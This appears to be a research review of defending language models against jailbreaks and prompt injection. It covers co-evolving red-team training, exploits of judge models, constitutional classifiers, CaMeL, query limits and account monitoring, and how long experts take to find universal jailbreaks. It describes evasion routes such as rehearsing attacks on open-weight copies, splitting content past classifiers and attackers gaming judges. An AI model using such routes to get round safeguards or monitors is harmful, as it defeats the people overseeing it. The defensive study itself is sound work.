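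EvoSafety's defender is a small separate model that writes a short safety text to place before each prompt. A defender trained only on harmful requests can learn to write the same refusal every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore mixed in grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded the defender only if the protected model still solved them. A program can check those answers exactly, but a mathematics problem looks nothing like an attack, so the defender can pass without learning to tell attacks from harmless requests that sound dangerous. The reported false positive rates of 0% and 0.5% come from mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how the system handles such requests.

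Attackers and defenders can both exploit the judge. Early in EvoSafety's training, the attacker found prompts that produced responses the judge scored as unsafe, even though those responses no longer had much to do with the original request. EvoSafety fixed this by giving no reward unless the rewritten prompt stayed close to the request in meaning.

The opposite error, in which the judge calls a harmful response safe, is harder to notice. The defender is rewarded for the response, and the attacker gets no reward for finding a real weakness. Neither reward exposes the error, and more training doesn't make anyone more likely to notice it. A judge that wasn't used in training can catch some of these cases. Liu and colleagues used different judges for PAIR and X-Teaming. EvoSafety used the same judge for training and for the defense tests, so those test results would not reveal the judge's errors.

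A defender can also lack a training signal. In AgentSafeEvo, Wang and colleagues run the defender several times on each attack and train it on the differences between those runs. If the defender fails every time, there are no differences and it learns nothing, just as an attacker learns nothing from a target that refuses every attempt. An attacker rewarded only for success will still learn to produce such attacks, so Wang and colleagues give more weight to tasks with mixed results. With this weighting, the attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench was 17.8%, compared with 22.9% for unweighted co-evolution.

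### Is a learning attacker better than a fixed one?

If the success signal helps defenders, training against an attacker that learns should produce a better defender than training against one that doesn't. Three of the teams tested this directly. The table gives attack success rates on the same test for the original model and for the models trained each way.

| Work | Test and model | Original model | Fixed attacks or attacker | Co-evolution |
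|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildJailbreak, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent-SafetyBench, Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |

Co-evolution did better each time, by margins ranging from large to negligible. Self-RedTeam had no advantage on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks from the internet, where it scored 10.6% and fixed training scored 10.4%. All the tests in the table use static test sets.

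The comparison by Yang and colleagues also shows that training scores can be misleading. When CoDeL's defender trained on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. When the attacker kept adapting, the rate fell more slowly and unevenly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. But on the benchmark, the defender trained on fixed attacks let through more than twice as many injections as the one trained against the adapting attacker.

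The gains didn't always make the models less useful. CoDeL rewards its defender for advancing the user's task and gives it a further reward of 2 for resisting the injection. The penalty for obeying the attacker is 8. The trained Qwen model completed 77.9% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, up from 63.2% before training. AgentSafeEvo's defender improved on two tests of general agent ability and stayed level on another.

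Self-RedTeam had to trade some safety for usefulness. Self-play alone lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in open-ended conversation fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding training on ordinary conversations raised the win rate to 38.1%, but it also raised the attack success rate to the 37.2% in the table.

### Attacks on the finished defenders

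The co-evolving attacker is a poor final test of the defender, because the defender was trained throughout to resist it. A better test uses attackers that had no part in training and can adapt to the finished model.

CoDeL came closest to this. Its team ran AutoDojo and ASPI, two adaptive suites built by others. The attack success rate was 8.1% on AutoDojo, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign, the best of the other defenses. On ASPI it was 12.4%, compared with 17.5%. These results are good for a model with 7 billion weights, but the rates are two and a half to four times the 3.2% that CoDeL's own attacker achieved at the end of training. The gap shows roughly how much a defender's own attacker can underestimate its vulnerability. Both suites use AgentDojo's tasks and tools, which the defender had practiced on.

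AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return, rather than only hiding an instruction in a document. Wang and colleagues tested the final attacker on 100 task outlines not used in training. It succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original defender and 49.82% against the final one.

That is real progress for the defender, but the attacker improved too. Before the two trained together, the attacker succeeded against the original defender 55.81% of the time. After training, the final attacker succeeded against the final defender 49.82% of the time, so the defender had gained only about six percentage points. The team made these measurements itself, using the attacker that the defender had trained against.

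EvoSafety's team tested its defender by replaying attacks that had already worked on the unprotected models, so none of the attacks could adapt to the defense. They succeeded 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.9% against TriPlay-RL, the best of the other methods. Jailbreak-R1, an attack method not used in training, succeeded against EvoSafety's defender 17.9% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 21.7% on Llama 3.1 70B. When used as a filter that blocks prompts, the defender caught more than 98% of the Jailbreak-R1 attacks. As with Self-RedTeam, the team ran the reported tests itself.

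A harder test would freeze the finished defender and let the attacker keep learning. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test, apparently with a defender from the start of training, and the attack success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. A defender trained for ten rounds should resist longer, but the rise is a reason not to judge it by its score at the end of training.

Co-evolution also produces a trained attacker whose skills transfer to other targets. AgentSafeEvo trained its attacker only against an 8-billion-weight model, but the attacker's success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. Training also raised the success rate of Peer Pressure's attacker from 12.4% to 27.8% against WildGuard, a safeguard classifier that had not trained with it. The classifier that had trained with it let through 9.3% of the same prompts. The defender's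 training protects only that defender. A developer can keep the attacker private, but someone else can run the same training to get one, and they don't need the resulting defender to be good enough to deploy.

### What an exact check buys

Pahwa and colleagues ran the same training algorithm with two kinds of check. For jailbreaks, a judge model decided whether an attack had worked, while for code security a program tested this by running the code.

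In the code version, the attacker edits a real application to add a feature and hide a known type of security flaw in the change. The defender reviews the change. The program builds the application in an isolated container, runs its tests and tries an actual exploit. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{red}} = F\,(1-q_B),$$

where $F$ is 1 only if the code works and the exploit has the intended result, and $q_B$ measures how confidently and correctly the defenders judged the change. In some rounds the attacker has to write a harmless change, and then earns its reward by making the defenders raise a false alarm. Code that doesn't build earns nothing, however suspicious it looks.

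Running the exploit is an exact check that avoids many errors. On 600 code changes, a method that inspected the code without running it flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of the changes that an exploit could trigger. An attacker rewarded by that method could score points for code that only looks dangerous, much as a jailbreak attacker can for a response that only looks harmful. Running the exploit also shows where the flaw begins and where it takes effect, so the defender can learn to locate flaws as well as detect them.

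Better verdicts did not make the defender generalize well. After training against a changing attacker, it was 87.0% accurate on new changes to the application it had trained on, but 64.8% accurate on four unfamiliar applications, where guessing would score 50%. On the unfamiliar applications, training on fixed examples gave 59.3%, and co-evolution with an attacker that never changed gave 60.8%. Training against a changing attacker therefore improved accuracy by 4.0 to 5.5 points. Both co-evolution runs used the exact check. The main comparisons don't include a defender trained on the weaker, inspection-only check, so they don't show how much of the 64.8% depends on running the code.

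In the jailbreak version, the attacker rewrites harmful requests and the defender is a safeguard classifier in front of an unprotected model. The attack success rate on WildGuardTest, a fixed set of prompts, fell from 36.0% to 4.6% according to a judge that was not used in training, and to 5.3% according to another judge. With WildGuard, a classifier of the same size, the rate was 8.9%. The trained classifier increased refusals of harmless requests from 2.1% to 3.8%.

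The jailbreak and code results come from tests that are too different to compare, though the jailbreak numbers look better despite relying on a weaker check. The code defender was tested on unfamiliar programs in languages it had never trained on, while the jailbreak classifier was tested on a fixed list of prompts that did not adapt to it.

The exact check is also limited, because each exploit program confirms only the type of flaw it targets. The researchers therefore had to choose the types before training began. Neither the reward nor the test covers flaws that take several steps or build up over several changes. The attacker learned new ways to hide known types of flaw but didn't learn new types. A judge model can assess kinds of harm nobody listed in advance, though it may be wrong. Jailbreak training usually has to rely on a judge model, because a program can't run a paragraph of dangerous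 advice to see whether it works.

Accurate training signals don't eliminate false alarms either. The code reviewer catches 84% of flawed changes in the application it trained on and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 1% of submitted changes are flawed, 7.8% of its alarms will be real.

### Patching an attack after it has worked

A defender that can respond quickly to successful attacks doesn't have to foresee every attack. To allow this, EvoSafety stores past successful attacks in a memory and, for each new prompt, retrieves the two most similar ones for the defender to consult. Adding a newly discovered attack takes no training.

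Adding attacks to the defender's memory had uneven results. It cut Jailbreak-R1's success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% on a 4-billion-weight model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on Llama 3.1 70B. It made almost no difference on attacks whose techniques the defender had already trained against. Similarity search is well suited to stopping variants of a known attack but weak against new ideas.

Further training on new attack techniques did more. Zhang and colleagues trained both the attacker and the defender on techniques they had kept out of the original training. The success rate of those attacks on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 12.5% to 2.3%, and resistance to older attacks held steady. This shows that the defender can learn a technique once someone has pointed it out.

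Simple arithmetic shows why speed matters to patching. Suppose an attacker needs time $S$ to find a working attack and the provider needs time $P$ to notice and stop it, after which the attacker starts again. The attacker then has a working attack for a share

$$\frac{P}{S+P}$$

of the time. If finding an attack takes three days and patching takes one, that is 25%. If automation cuts the search to three hours and patching still takes a day, it is 89%. Cutting the patching time to three hours as well brings it back to 50%. The model is generous to the defender, since it assumes that each patch works completely and that the attacker learns nothing from earlier rounds.

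Automation can shorten both times, but $P$ includes steps that training on a judge's verdicts doesn't speed up. The provider has to detect the attack in its ordinary traffic, and it can't do so before the real attempt if the attacker rehearses on a private copy of an open model. The provider also has to check that the patch hasn't started blocking harmless requests, and a handful of mathematics problems isn't enough to test that.

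## Can defenders withhold the signal or narrow their own task?

Fast patching shortens the time an attack stays useful. A provider can also make attacks take longer to find, without further training, by revealing less about each attempt and allowing fewer attempts. Or it can defend a smaller area well instead of trying to resist every attack on every topic.

### What each restriction costs the attacker

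The easiest signals for a provider to withhold are scores, such as a filter's confidence or the model's probabilities. Without them, an attacker can't see which failed attempts came closer to working. But the PAIR and Best-of-N attacks needed only the text of the replies. A provider also can't hide a success, because the harmful answer is what the attacker wants.

Uniform refusals hide which part of the system stopped an attempt. Suppose a request has to get past a prompt filter, the model's own training and a response filter, and one variation in 20 gets past each. An attacker who can tell the refusals apart and work on each layer separately needs about 60 attempts on average to get past all three. If the refusals look the same, the attacker has to beat all three at once, which takes about $20^3 = 8{,}000$ attempts. Real layers are less independent, so the gap is smaller.

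Honest users need to know when a safeguard has blocked them and what they can do about it, and uniform refusals hide this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), people whose harmless prompts get blocked can easily retry them on a less capable model. An attacker who is offered the retry also learns that a safeguard blocked the prompt.

A query limit helps most when the defense is already good. Best-of-N attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of requests within 100 attempts, so a limit of 100 would not have stopped them. Attackers had up to 320 attempts per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon, and a limit of 150 would have prevented about three-fifths of the successful attacks.

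Closing accounts can cost the attacker far more than the queries do. If an attack needs $n$ attempts, the provider blocks a share $f$ of them and closes an account after $k$ blocked attempts, the total cost is roughly

$$C = n\,c_q + \frac{n f}{k}\,c_a,$$

where $c_q$ is the price of a query and $c_a$ the price of a new account. Take 100,000 attempts at a tenth of a cent each, nearly all of them blocked. The queries cost $100. If the provider closes accounts after 20 blocks, the attacker also needs about 5,000 accounts, which at $5 each cost $25,000. Identity checks raise $c_a$ further.

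### The provider learns from failed attempts too

A single suspicious message is weak evidence because false alarms are so common, but a series of them is much stronger evidence. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and a user sends 1,000 harmless requests in a month. That user would be blocked 0.5 times on average, and would have about a one in 6,000 chance of being blocked five or more times. An attacker who is blocked on 90% of attempts will usually reach five blocks within six attempts.

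Monitoring changes the difference in feedback that the argument about automation relies on. When an attacker works on a private copy of a model, only the attacker learns from a failure, but on a monitored service the provider also learns something about the account behind each blocked attempt.

In practice, though, false alarms aren't spread evenly. A virologist or security engineer could reach five blocks in an afternoon of ordinary work, so automatic bans would fall on the people with the best reasons to ask. A provider can respond more gradually. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI describes treating accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively and improving how its safeguards use context from several conversations. The GPT-5.6 system card also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

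Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report a fully automated attack that beat leading classifier safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, with no feedback except whether each attempt was blocked. Withholding scores is therefore not enough to stop a determined attacker. But the search triggered many blocks, so the paper recommends monitoring across many attempts. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also used accounts that the providers had exempted from bans, so the result leaves open how far an attacker with ordinary accounts would get.

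### Rehearsing where nobody is watching

A provider can hide probabilities and gradients, limit queries and close accounts, but an attacker can avoid all these restrictions by downloading an open-weight model. The attacker can develop attacks on that model and use the monitored service only to try the finished ones.

How much this helps depends on how often attacks transfer. If 2% of the attacks developed on the substitute also work on the real target, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average. In the example above, that takes three accounts instead of 5,000.

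The evidence on transfer is mixed. Text that Zou and colleagues optimized on open models often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but hardly ever on Claude. Mia and colleagues list weak transfer to strongly aligned models and the need for many queries among the common limitations of black-box attacks on chat interfaces. Transfer should be hardest against a provider's private classifier, because no public model was trained to do quite the same job. A company that relies on an open-weight classifier, like the one in *Claudini*, lacks this protection because an attacker can develop attacks on an exact copy.

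Some attackers don't need transfer, because an open model can already answer their question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, that whoever runs the model can switch off any monitoring, and that the developer can't patch a copy it doesn't host. Using 2025 data, the report estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions on a closed model therefore limit access to a given capability only until open models catch up.

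### Guarding only a few topics

Defenders have a much easier task if they cover only a small share of harmful requests instead of all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguard classifiers from Anthropic that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition of failure is also narrower, since the classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

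Narrowing the defender's task this way also makes the attacker's task harder, because one harmful answer is no longer enough. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert building a weapon needs help with many steps and can't check the answers. If a process has ten steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. The 60% comes from their most successful tester, and they use it in a similar model that also gives credit for partial answers. The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next.

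The classifiers learn from synthetic data:

1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for both lists.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples or add known jailbreak techniques, and a language model writes further attacks.
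4. Developers train one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses. The second updates its verdict with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The training still uses known attacks, but the response classifier has less to generalize over because it has to recognize weapons information in the answer, no matter how strange the prompt was. To evade the classifier, an attacker has to make the model disguise its answer, which often makes the answer worse.

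Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The testers knew the system's architecture. For most of the program, they could also resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a non-expert attacker would get.

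The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for it to be deployed. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which suggests how much narrowing the topic reduces refusals.

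The 95% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks. People later attacked a version of the classifiers in a public contest, which Davies and colleagues summarize. Over seven days and roughly 3,700 combined hours, four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, one of them with a fully universal jailbreak.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with attacks that had beaten the earlier design by splitting up or disguising harmful content so that neither classifier recognized it. Two of these attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Both left the attacker with a less capable model, but the size of the loss differed greatly, and a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

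The new classifier reads the response together with the prompt. Doing that for every conversation takes a lot of computation, so the final system works in two stages. A linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, checks everything with almost no added computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block. A false alarm from the probe therefore adds only some computation.

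The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute, previous generation = 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
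| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds much less compute than the previous generation did. If the previous generation's overhead was roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system's is less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate is based on a single vulnerability. If every attempt were equally likely to find a vulnerability, a system no better than the previous generation would do this well about 15% of the time. The protected models and some of the questions and rewards also differed. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing, which is good evidence that it resists attackers of that skill. But experts outside the reward program,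 using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe.

The fall in refusals is also smaller when measured against the previous-generation system. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own table gives 0.073% for that system. The 0.05% rate is still low, at a hundredth of the 5% common in research on detectors.

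### When honest and harmful requests look alike

A narrow classifier works best on topics that few honest people ask about in detail. Cybersecurity is much harder because testing a company's defenses and attacking them involve many of the same steps. Anthropic says it gave its Claude Fable 5 model a wide "safety margin", which blocks many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more blocking than on its Opus 5 model. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can interfere with harmless use.

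Defenders can reduce the harm from false alarms by giving the user something other than a refusal. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An honest user still gets help, so Anthropic can set the classifiers with a wider safety margin. An attacker who triggers them gets only what Opus 4.8 could already do.

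### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

A developer can sometimes defend against prompt injection without having to recognize attacks. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed one way to do this, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any action that would break a security policy.

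In the earlier example, an email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files. The first model wrote the program before anything read the email, and the program has no step for forwarding files. The injected text can't add one, however it is worded, so searching for better wording doesn't help the attacker. The developer's security claim now covers a small program that people can inspect, instead of all possible inputs.

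The design makes the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It works poorly when the right next step depends on a document, such as when a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's message requests. Someone also has to write the policies. The guarantee covers only actions, so an injection could still make a summary false or misleading.

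CaMeL trusts the user, so it doesn't help against jailbreaks, which come from the user. The harm from a jailbreak is usually in the text of the answer, which goes to the person who asked for it, so the software has no unauthorized action to block.

The nearest equivalent is to make the model unable to give that user the harmful answer, however they ask. OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data before training can prevent a model from learning dangerous capabilities while keeping useful ones, which would also help with open-weight models. It isn't yet clear how precisely developers can do this.

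### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It tested two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

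Progress on one topic is weak evidence of progress on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, Davies gave figures for a single model and for recent models from different companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a later test of GPT-5.5.

| Target | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier model, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
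| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes to 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, malicious cyber requests | 6 hours |

Davies attributes the gains more to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, than to models becoming more capable. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. He also calls time a rough metric. The testers have been improving, so a defense could have become stronger even if breaking it still takes them five hours. They are also among the most practiced attackers anywhere, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer.

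The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security company Penligent, the system card reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took measures against them.

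### Does a higher price count as a reversal?

A defense that takes an expert seven hours to break doesn't meet the strict standard that Nasr and colleagues use. Even at $200 an hour, those seven hours cost $1,400, which is trivial for a state or a criminal group.

Defenders also spend far more than this. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Comparing that with the cost of one attack is a little unfair, because the search protects against every attacker at once. But attackers can also benefit from each other's spending, since anyone can reuse a published jailbreak until the provider blocks it.

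How hard a jailbreak is to get matters much more for people without skill or money. Anyone who could copy text could use a public attack that worked in 10 minutes. When an expert has to invent a new one, most would-be misusers have to find that expert or give up. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for availability, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

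Automation threatens this kind of protection. Davies and colleagues needed months to develop their attack, but a program can repeat the search without the experts who designed it. An attacker would then need mainly queries and accounts, so hours of expert time would be a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. A provider that monitors for series of attempts can still make attacks harder, even if its classifier can't stop every one.

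The UK AI Security Institute makes a more limited claim, that strong safeguards delay misuse. It describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily get it. The value of this delay depends on how people use it. OpenAI's testing suggests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, safeguards that hold back most attackers for a few months could let software maintainers fix many of those flaws before an open model can find them too.
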